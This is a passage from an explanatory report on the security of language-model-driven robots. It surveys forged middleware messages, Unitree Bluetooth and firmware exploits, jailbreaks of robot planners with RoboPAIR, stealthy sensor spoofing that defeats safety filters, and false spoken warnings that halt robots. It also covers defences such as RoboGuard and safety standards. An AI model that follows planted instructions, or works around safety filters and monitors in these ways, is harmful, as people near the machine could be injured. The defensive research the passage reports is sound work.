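Without these features, an attacker on the network could send false speed commands to the motor program. If the navigation program sends 10 commands a second, the attacker sends 100, and the motors follow the latest one, the genuine commands control the motors for at most about a tenth of the time.

A forged message can also plant a program on a robot. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes such a flaw in the Go2, the robot dog from the RoboPAIR experiments. According to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, the Go2 didn't check who had sent messages on one of its DDS topics. Someone on the same network could send it code, which the robot saved and linked to a button on its controller. When the owner pressed the button, the code ran with full control of the robot's computer. The link remained after a restart.

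A forged message can change more of a robot's behaviour when a language model reads it. A conventional navigation program that receives "lift 2 closed" takes another route and ignores any text it has no code to handle. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, the Wuhan survey, points out that a language-model planner may receive such messages as text and treat them as trusted evidence. If the lift message adds that ward 4's deliveries now go to the loading bay, the planner may change the destination as well as the route.

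Authentication is more useful here than against a sign in the corridor, because the robot's designers know which programs should be sending messages. They could, for example, allow the door software to report only on doors.

### When ROS 2's security features fail

These features depend on how people store the keys. A certificate authority, which consists of a key and a certificate, certifies every program's identity. ROS 2's tools keep the authority's key and the programs' own keys in a folder called a keystore. If developers copy the whole keystore onto each robot, a thief who takes one robot can create a valid identity for a hostile program. The other robots would then accept the program's messages and send it encrypted replies.

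The Wuhan survey cites a 2025 proof of concept, *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, that compromised an autonomous machine by stealing its keystore. It also cites *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, a 2022 study that bypassed the security features in experiments. A mistyped folder name can also leave a program unprotected, because ROS 2's permissive mode starts programs without security when their keys are missing. In the stricter mode, the same typing error stops the program from starting.

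### UniPwn

The best-documented flaws in commercial robots are in models made by the Chinese company Unitree. On 20 September 2025, security researchers published UniPwn, an attack through the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected.

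The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range but didn't need the owner's password. All the robots used the same built-in encryption key, and anyone who had it could pass the login check. One of the researchers had already published the key. The robot then inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could put their own commands in those fields. *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, a separate analysis from December 2025, also found the built-in key in the Go2.

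The researchers called the flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could automatically find and infect others in range. That conclusion follows from the shared key, but the published accounts describe no test in which UniPwn spread through a fleet.

Unitree's response was slow. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from the hackers' group AHA!, records that the researchers first contacted Unitree in May and that the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! found that recent updates still hadn't fixed the flaw.

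### What the G1 sends home

In a ten-minute recording of the G1's network traffic, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre found that the robot sent a status report to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its operator (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2025). The reports covered its battery, joints, orientation and running software. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), the longer account of the research, adds that the update program also connected to these servers and could receive commands.

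It is less clear whether the robot sent sound or pictures. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) says the research found recurrent audio capture sent to distant servers, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that their limited inspection couldn't confirm this. They measured about 1.03 million bits a second on the main connection, while a report of 4.6 KB every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits a second. The reports can't account for the measured rate, unless it was a brief peak. The remaining traffic could have included audio, but the rate doesn't show what it contained.

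The local risk is better established. Unitree's G1 robot sent sound, video and laser scans over unencrypted DDS, so someone on the same network could intercept them without access to the company's servers.

### The 2026 sequels

In August 2026, Laflamme published two more ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, the research and education version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes the first, which starts from the robot's network. A gateway that required no login passed messages into DDS, and a chatbot program then let the attacker save a file where another program would run it.

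The second attack started over Bluetooth. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key, which only Unitree's cloud could decrypt. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the cloud decrypted it for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. The key gave access to the Wi-Fi settings, where a memory error let the attacker run code.

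Laflamme showed that one compromised G1 could attack another, but tested this on only two robots in one room. The test doesn't show how far the attack would spread among dozens of robots that move in and out of range.

Unitree responded much better this time. It added the ownership check to its cloud in July, and *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that it paid Laflamme $5,000 for the two attacks. Firmware released on 1 September reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked it (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026). In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another command-injection flaw in the Go2, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and no known attacks.

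### The link to a cloud planner

The delivery robot's planner is in the cloud, so an attacker can also cut the robot off from its planner by jamming the hospital's Wi-Fi, without breaking any encryption. The robot therefore needs an onboard rule for what to do without a plan. Stopping at once is reasonable in an empty corridor, but could block a fire door.

An attacker may also replace the operator. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., INCIBE lists three flaws in the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. One could let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in. Another could let an attacker on the local network disconnect the real operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix.

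A subtler attack is to substitute the model. The robot normally checks a server's certificate before trusting its answers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found this check turned off in the G1's chat program, so someone who controlled the network could have posed as the server. Even a valid certificate only identifies the server, so it wouldn't reveal that someone at the provider had replaced the planner with a different model. Attestation could, if it covers the model's weights as well as the code.

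A stolen credential can endanger a whole fleet if its permissions are too broad. A researcher found that the certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could send commands to others in the same Amazon cloud region. He bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On models with a camera, he could also watch live video. In 24 hours he saw about 674,000 vacuums, identified by serial number, whose replies suggested that they had the command feature, but he didn't take them over. The maker fixed the permissions in its cloud in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

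Updates are the most direct way to attack every robot at once. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots accept altered firmware as genuine. The robots decrypt updates with a key derived from constants in their own software, so anyone who extracts those constants can derive the key and encrypt a false update. A digital signature would prevent this, because the robots would check updates with a public key, while the private key needed to sign them would stay with the maker.

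An attacker would still have to deliver the false update. When AHA! published the flaw in February, there was no publicly documented way to do that without the owner's knowledge. The group hadn't notified Unitree because, it said, the company had been hostile to such reports in the past.

Signatures also fail if an intruder controls the maker's release process, as happened with LiteLLM's packages. A hospital can limit the damage by updating one or two robots first and the rest later. That would catch an update that breaks the robots immediately, but probably not a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered.

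### How a false message spreads

A robot can also mislead other robots without infecting their software. For example, an attacker could get one delivery robot to report that the pharmacy has moved. If the other robots' planners accept the report and repeat it, each becomes another source of the false information.

The Wuhan survey cites several simulated experiments on such attacks. *When Prompts Control Robots* studies how injected instructions pass between agents. InfectBot examines how one compromised robot's unsafe actions spread to the robots it works with. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* covers outside attackers and attackers who already have privileges within the system. The survey gives no fleet sizes or infection counts for these experiments, and it calls for standard tests of how far an attack spreads and through how many robots. Rates measured in simulation may not hold in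 a hospital, where robots lose their connections and staff intervene.

A simple model shows what determines the spread. If each deceived robot sends the message to *n* robots that haven't yet heard it, and each accepts and repeats it with probability *q*, the average number of new victims per robot is

*R* = *n* × *q*

With *n* = 5 and *q* = 30%, *R* is 1.5, so the falsehood tends to spread until few robots are left to deceive. If better checks reduce *q* to 10%, *R* is 0.5, and the expected number of deceived robots in a large fleet is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, including the first. These numbers are invented, but they show that an imperfect check can contain an outbreak. Such a check helps much less if all the robots read the same memory, because one false entry can reach the whole fleet at once.

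### Source checks and voting

If every robot signs its messages, an outsider can't impersonate one. But a compromised robot still has its key and can sign false messages. The receiving robot therefore also has to check whether the sender is authorized to send that kind of message. A delivery robot might be allowed to report an obstacle but not to change another robot's destination.

The survey describes a defence called the CPV Gate, which checks where a claim came from and then looks for independent evidence that it is true. Another defence gives each robot's model a separate context, so that hostile text in one doesn't directly enter another. This can't stop every falsehood from spreading, since robots that work together still have to exchange some information. Researchers tested both defences in simulation.

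Robots can also vote. Suppose *n* robots report whether a corridor is blocked, and at most *f* of them are compromised. If the others all report correctly and a trusted program counts the votes, the majority is right as long as

*n* − *f* > *f*, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1

A compromised robot can send one robot a message that a corridor is blocked and another a message that it is clear, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. The classic result for reaching agreement without signatures is that *n* robots can tolerate *f* compromised ones only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1, so tolerating one takes four robots. With a trusted counter, which prevents a robot from sending conflicting messages, three robots can tolerate one compromised robot and five can tolerate two.

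Both formulas assume a limit on *f*, which flaws like UniPwn make doubtful. If every robot has the same firmware, an attacker who can compromise one can probably compromise them all, and a unanimous vote then proves nothing. The same is true if a single deceived cloud planner writes all the robots' reports. Honest robots can also all be wrong at once, for example when they read the same false sign. A hospital will rarely have three robots in one corridor, so it would often do better to check a robot's claim against a different kind of source, such as the lift's controller.

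### Does the lack of research matter?

Only 6 of the 58 attack records and 2 of the 61 defence records in the Wuhan survey involve middleware, networks or external services, the lowest ratio of defences to attacks among the survey's twelve entry points. One defence checks the structure of commands, and the other tries to detect someone intercepting a military robot's traffic. Neither addresses how to manage cryptographic keys across a fleet. But the survey deliberately leaves out most conventional robot security research, so these counts overstate how neglected the field as a whole is.

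On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could exploit the flaws in 167 of the database's 255 robot-specific records over a network, without a login or any action by the user. About half of the 255 (127) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software.

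These counts cover flaws rather than attacks, and they partly reflect which robots researchers can afford. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and cheap, so a long list of Unitree flaws doesn't prove that a more expensive robot is safer. The reports on Unitree, Shark and Ghost Robotics describe demonstrations by researchers, not confirmed criminal attacks. But in several of those demonstrations, researchers gained control of a real machine without deceiving its model, so middleware and fleet security are a more immediate concern for a hospital than one would expect from the number of papers.

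## What keeps a robot's actions safe when its model is deceived?

An attacker can deceive the delivery robot's planner with a planted notice or bypass it with forged messages. Either attack can injure someone in the corridor only if the robot moves, so engineers can put checks between the planner and the motors. A plan verifier, the check farthest from the motors, compares the whole plan with written rules. The next check, a safety filter, limits each movement so that it satisfies a mathematical condition. A hardware stop, closest to the motors, cuts the power independently of the planner.

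### Checking a plan against written rules

RoboGuard is a plan verifier that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. It starts from rules in ordinary language. The three rules in their tests were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. Which areas are hazardous depends on the building, so RoboGuard first has to apply the rules to the robot's surroundings.

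A second language model does this. It reads the rules, a list of the robot's functions and the robot's map, which records regions, objects and the paths between them. It then reasons through each rule and writes a formula in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, never or eventually. If the hospital's map includes an isolation room, "avoid hazardous areas" might become

**G** ¬goto(isolation_room)

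where **G** means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". This model never sees the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't reach it directly.

Ordinary software then combines the formulas and checks the proposed plan against them one action at a time. If the plan satisfies them all, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard withholds it. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard blocks every plan that violates the formulas, however the attacker worded the request.

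They tested this with 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, in three kinds of simulated environment. GPT-4o was both the planner and the second model. Some of the attacks used RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreaking method that had worked on the Go2 robot dog.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
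| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with a view of the formulas and the map | – | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard on. These results are good, but the samples are small. Zero successes in 35 attempts is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 8%, and ten tasks are too few to rule out RoboGuard wrongly blocking one safe task in five.

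The successful attacks succeeded because the second model had left something out of the formulas. It had trouble with rules about timing and with subtle meanings, such as a hammer being a possible weapon as well as a tool. Without step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

A formula about places also leaves out speed and force. "Go to ward 4" passes the check whether the robot moves slowly or fast. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not suit cases where the physics of the movement is critical.

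### Limiting each movement

*Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) describes a safety filter as a program that takes a controller's proposed action and the machine's current state, and returns an action that is physically safe in that state. The proposed action can come from any controller, including a deceived model.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is zero or more as long as the state is safe. Arnström and Teixeira's example amounts to a vehicle approaching a wall, with acceleration and braking of up to 1 m/s². If *d* is the distance to the wall and *v* the speed, then

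*h* = 2*d* − *v*<sup>2</sup>

Stopping takes *v*<sup>2</sup>/2 metres at this braking rate, so *h* ≥ 0 means that the vehicle can still stop in time. The filter also prevents *h* from falling too fast as it nears zero, by requiring

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −2*h*

For a vehicle moving towards the wall with acceleration *u*, this works out to

*u* ≤ (2*d* − *v*<sup>2</sup>)/*v* − 1

When the vehicle is moving at 1 m/s, it may accelerate fully at 1.5 m from the wall. At 1 m from the wall it may hold its speed but not accelerate, and at 0.5 m it must brake as hard as it can. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the controller requested, so it often slows a robot that a cruder check would stop.

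### Which checks can't wait for a remote model

The wall example assumes that braking starts at once. A real robot keeps moving while it detects a danger and decides what to do. With a reaction delay *t* and braking *a*, it needs

*vt* + *v*<sup>2</sup>/(2*a*)

to stop. Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². With a delay of 0.2 seconds, which an onboard check might achieve, it stops in 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 m. If it waits 2 seconds for an answer from a remote model, it needs 3.00 + 0.56 = 3.56 m. To stop within 0.86 m despite the longer delay, it would have to slow to about 0.41 m/s. If someone jams the Wi-Fi, the answer may never come.

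Collision avoidance and speed limits therefore have to run on the robot. A remote model can check the destination or the order of the stops, because the robot can wait at the pharmacy for the answer.

RoboGuard needs one query to a language model for each check, so it suits these slower decisions. In one of the real-world trials, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore, then added a constraint when the robot found someone. If the query for that constraint had taken 2 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would have travelled 3 m before the constraint existed.

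*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, the Wuhan University survey, recommends a similar division. Fast geometric checks would enforce hard limits, while a large model would review the robot's behaviour less often, and also when something looked unusual.

### Stops outside the planner's control

A hardware stop can be as simple as an emergency button or a switch behind the bumper, wired to cut the motors' power or apply the brakes. It works even if an attacker controls the planner and the navigation software, provided neither can turn it off. The Go2's obstacle avoidance did not meet this condition, because the robot's language model could switch it off. A stop signal that travels through the robot's ordinary middleware has a similar weakness, since an attacker who can forge speed commands may also be able to block or cancel the signal.

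A simple circuit gives an attacker few ways to attack it, but it also detects very little. A bumper switch, for example, reacts only on contact, so it can reduce the harm of a collision but can't detect that the robot is taking a box of medicines to the wrong room.

### How new is the problem?

In a February 2026 survey, Ma and colleagues argue that weaknesses in language models and conventional flaws in machines don't fully explain why embodied systems fail. They make four claims about what else goes wrong. The table applies each claim to the delivery robot and compares it with what control engineers already knew.

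| Claim | Example | Already known? |
|---|---|---|
| A sensible instruction can be physically unsafe | "Hurry to ward 4" makes sense, but a fully loaded robot may tip over on the corner | Partly. Older planners also used simplified physics, but they didn't take goals from free conversation |
| The same action has different results in different states | Accelerating is safe 1.5 m from a wall and dangerous at 0.5 m | Yes. A safety filter's limits depend on the state |
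| Errors grow through the loop | A small steering error changes the camera's view, which leads to a worse decision | Largely. Controlling such errors is a central purpose of feedback |
| Safe steps can add up to an unsafe course | Each small acceleration avoids the wall, until the robot can no longer stop | Yes for movement, much less so for goals |

The claim about states is the least new. Ma and colleagues think that digital systems, unlike robots, produce identical outputs from identical inputs, but even the result of a command to delete a file depends on what the file contains.

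Control engineers also have a good answer to the claim about safe steps, because a barrier function is designed to keep a machine that starts in a safe state in one, however many steps it takes. This works only for dangers that the function describes. Ma and colleagues point out that a controller can obey every physical limit while carrying out an unsafe goal. For example, the delivery robot could take morphine to a thief without touching anyone or exceeding its speed limit.

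They also describe problems that arise between a robot's layers. Perception software rarely passes on how uncertain it is, so a planner may treat a doubtful reading as fact. The planner also works more slowly than the controller, which can keep following a plan after the corridor has changed. Engineers knew about both problems long before language models, but with a learned model in the loop, they usually can't prove that feedback will correct an error. In the patch experiments on simulated arms, many runs still failed after the researchers removed the patch.

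Most of the four claims therefore describe familiar problems that familiar tools still help with. The bigger change is where goals come from. A conventional factory robot follows a program that an engineer wrote and tested, while the delivery robot's goal can depend on a sentence that almost anyone in the building might have written.

Li and colleagues criticise Ma and colleagues' survey for not sorting attacks and defences by component. A robot designer would indeed need a more detailed guide to decide where each check belongs.

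### When a check relies on forged information

Both the plan verifier and the safety filter depend on a description of the world. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example is 0.5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 1 m/s, but a forged reading puts the wall 1.5 m away. The filter will calculate correctly from the false distance and permit full acceleration when only full braking would prevent a crash.

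A sudden one-metre jump in a sensor reading might set off an alarm, but Arnström and Teixeira designed an attack that avoids this. The target system estimates its state by combining sensor readings with its own predictions, and it raises an alarm if a reading differs too much from the prediction. The attacker keeps every false reading just within the permitted difference and always shifts it in the direction that makes the machine seem safer. In a simulation, the estimate drifted away from the true state and the safety filter accepted unsafe actions.

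This attacker needs a lot of access. They must replace sensor readings and know both the alarm threshold and the system's current estimate. They also need a dangerous command for the weakened filter to let through, which a deceived planner could supply. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) describes a later, data-driven version of the attack.

The constant direction of the errors can reveal the attack. Ordinary sensor noise should sometimes make the machine seem safer and sometimes less safe, so Arnström and Teixeira propose an alarm for errors that keep making it seem safer. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) instead reconstructs the true state despite forged readings before the filter uses it. Such methods generally need enough uncompromised sensors to identify the compromised ones.

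Some robots decide whether an action is safe by using a world model, which predicts the action's results. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a confident but false prediction of safety a "predictive safety illusion". In their hypothetical example, an attacker puts up a sticker that corrupts the camera view of a robot near a glass door. The world model predicts no obstacle in the next three seconds, so the robot treats the movement as safe and drives into the door.

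An attacker could produce the same illusion without touching the camera. Liu and colleagues describe three other targets: the world model's physics, the rules it applies and its estimate of its own uncertainty. For example, a model that overestimates the grip of a wet floor will predict that the robot can stop when it can't.

They propose measuring how often a robot carries out unsafe actions that its checker predicted were safe. This requires records of the prediction, the checker's decision and the actual result, and they found no public benchmark that provides all three.

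RoboGuard has the same weakness. In its hardest test, the attacker could read the robot's map but couldn't change it, so the 5.2% success rate doesn't cover forged maps. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures. The second model also reads the map as text, so hostile text might still reach that model if the mapping software copied words from a sign into an object's label.

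Checking the camera's readings against a laser scanner's might not help at a glass door, because a laser can also miss clear glass. An ultrasonic sensor, which detects echoes, would be a better choice.

### Why late checks aren't enough

Researchers have concentrated on defending the action interface, where a model's output becomes a command. Of the 61 defence records in the Wuhan survey, 46 cover this interface, 22 cover planning and 18 cover execution, with some records counted more than once. Only 5 of the survey's 58 attack records involve direct attacks on execution.

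Checking commands just before they reach the motors can stop a dangerous movement whether it began with a jailbreak, an adversarial patch or a forged message. A vision-language-action model may also produce no readable plan that could be checked earlier.

The survey nevertheless argues that late checks "cannot substitute for upstream integrity". A monitor near the motors can check whether a movement is immediately dangerous, but it may be unable to detect a poisoned memory or another robot's false report. If a planted notice redirects medicines to the loading bay, every movement on the way can be safe. An earlier check could catch the attack by comparing the destination with the nurse's request.

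Late checks also leave the cause of the error in place. If the robot's memory contains a false note that the way to ward 4 leads through a wall, the filter will stop the robot at the wall on every delivery until someone deletes the note. The survey's argument is therefore convincing for false goals and false memories, but a late check still matters most when a person suddenly steps in front of the robot.

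### False stops as a cost and as a weapon

Any check will sometimes stop a robot needlessly, and because these checks run so often, even a tiny error rate matters. A check that runs ten times a second and wrongly stops the robot once in 100,000 checks will cause about three false stops in an eight-hour shift. Each stop could delay a medicine or block a corridor, and staff who see too many may start to ignore the robot's warnings.

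An attacker can also cause false stops. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) added short safety warnings to the transcript of what a simulated home robot heard. In a real building, such warnings could come from a hidden loudspeaker. The warnings contained no jailbreak, and a robot should normally obey them.

They tested four models with seven sets of instructions, one of which told the model to treat all audio as unreliable. The table shows results for the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" includes full stops, needless alerts to people, and pauses to acknowledge the warning.

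| Model | Stopped, ordinary instructions | Stopped, told to distrust audio | Any disruption, told to distrust audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% |

Qwen rarely stopped completely when told to distrust audio, but it kept pausing to output a message that it had heard the warning and would ignore it. It also paused fairly often without an attack, so Steinberg and Gal attribute only 31.5 percentage points of its 98% rate to the false warnings.

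Worse, the instruction caused all four models to respond to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. True and false warnings can use the same words, so a model with only the transcript can't reliably tell them apart.

Different warnings together usually stopped the robot more often than one warning repeated. In a separate test, Qwen stopped in 90.0% of trials with two different warnings and in 45.8% with the same warning twice. The models seem to treat different warnings as independent evidence, although they all come from the attacker. Warnings that a camera could check tended to work less well. For example, a claim that liquid had spilled on the floor stopped the robot less often than a claim that the motor was overheating.

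Steinberg and Gal recommend moving the decision out of the language model, for example by verifying the speaker's voice before transcription or by using hardware interlocks, which physically prevent movement under set conditions. They didn't test these remedies. Voice verification would need an exception for emergencies, so that a visitor who sees the robot rolling towards a child can stop it.

A hospital can't make emergency stops both available to everyone and impossible to abuse, but it can limit how many robots one false stop affects. Someone who presses a robot's emergency button has to stand beside it and stops only that robot, while an attacker who compromises a cloud transcription service could send false warnings to a whole fleet. The hospital could let anyone stop a robot with its button but require authentication for stop commands sent over the network. After a spoken warning,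 the robot could pause while its own sensors checked the path, and call staff if the sensors couldn't tell whether it was clear.

### What safety standards require about attacks

Safety engineers traditionally estimate how often a part will fail by accident. Those estimates are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attack, because attackers can cause a rare failure whenever that helps them.

The main standard for industrial robots now covers cybersecurity. The new edition, ISO 10218-1:2025 (ISO, 2025), has a clause on cybersecurity in robot design and another on the cybersecurity information that the instruction handbook must include. It also covers emergency stops, speed monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

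The trade magazine ELE Times reports that manufacturers must now carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment. The standard refers to IEC TS 63074:2023 for this, which refers to IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial control system security. ANSI, the US standards body, says the new requirements cover cybersecurity only as far as it affects the safety of industrial robots. They might therefore not cover a flaw that exposed a robot's video without affecting its movement.

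Steinberg and Gal note that ISO 10218 doesn't address attacks that exploit how a language model interprets words. A manufacturer could include false warnings and hostile signs in its risk assessment, but a general duty to assess risks is much weaker than a requirement to test for them.

ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025) does not cover the delivery robot, because it excludes healthcare robots, medical robots and service robots in places open to the public. The hospital could still borrow from the standard when writing its purchase contract, and add tests that the standard lacks, such as whether the robot stops in time when an attacker controls its planner, map or network connection.
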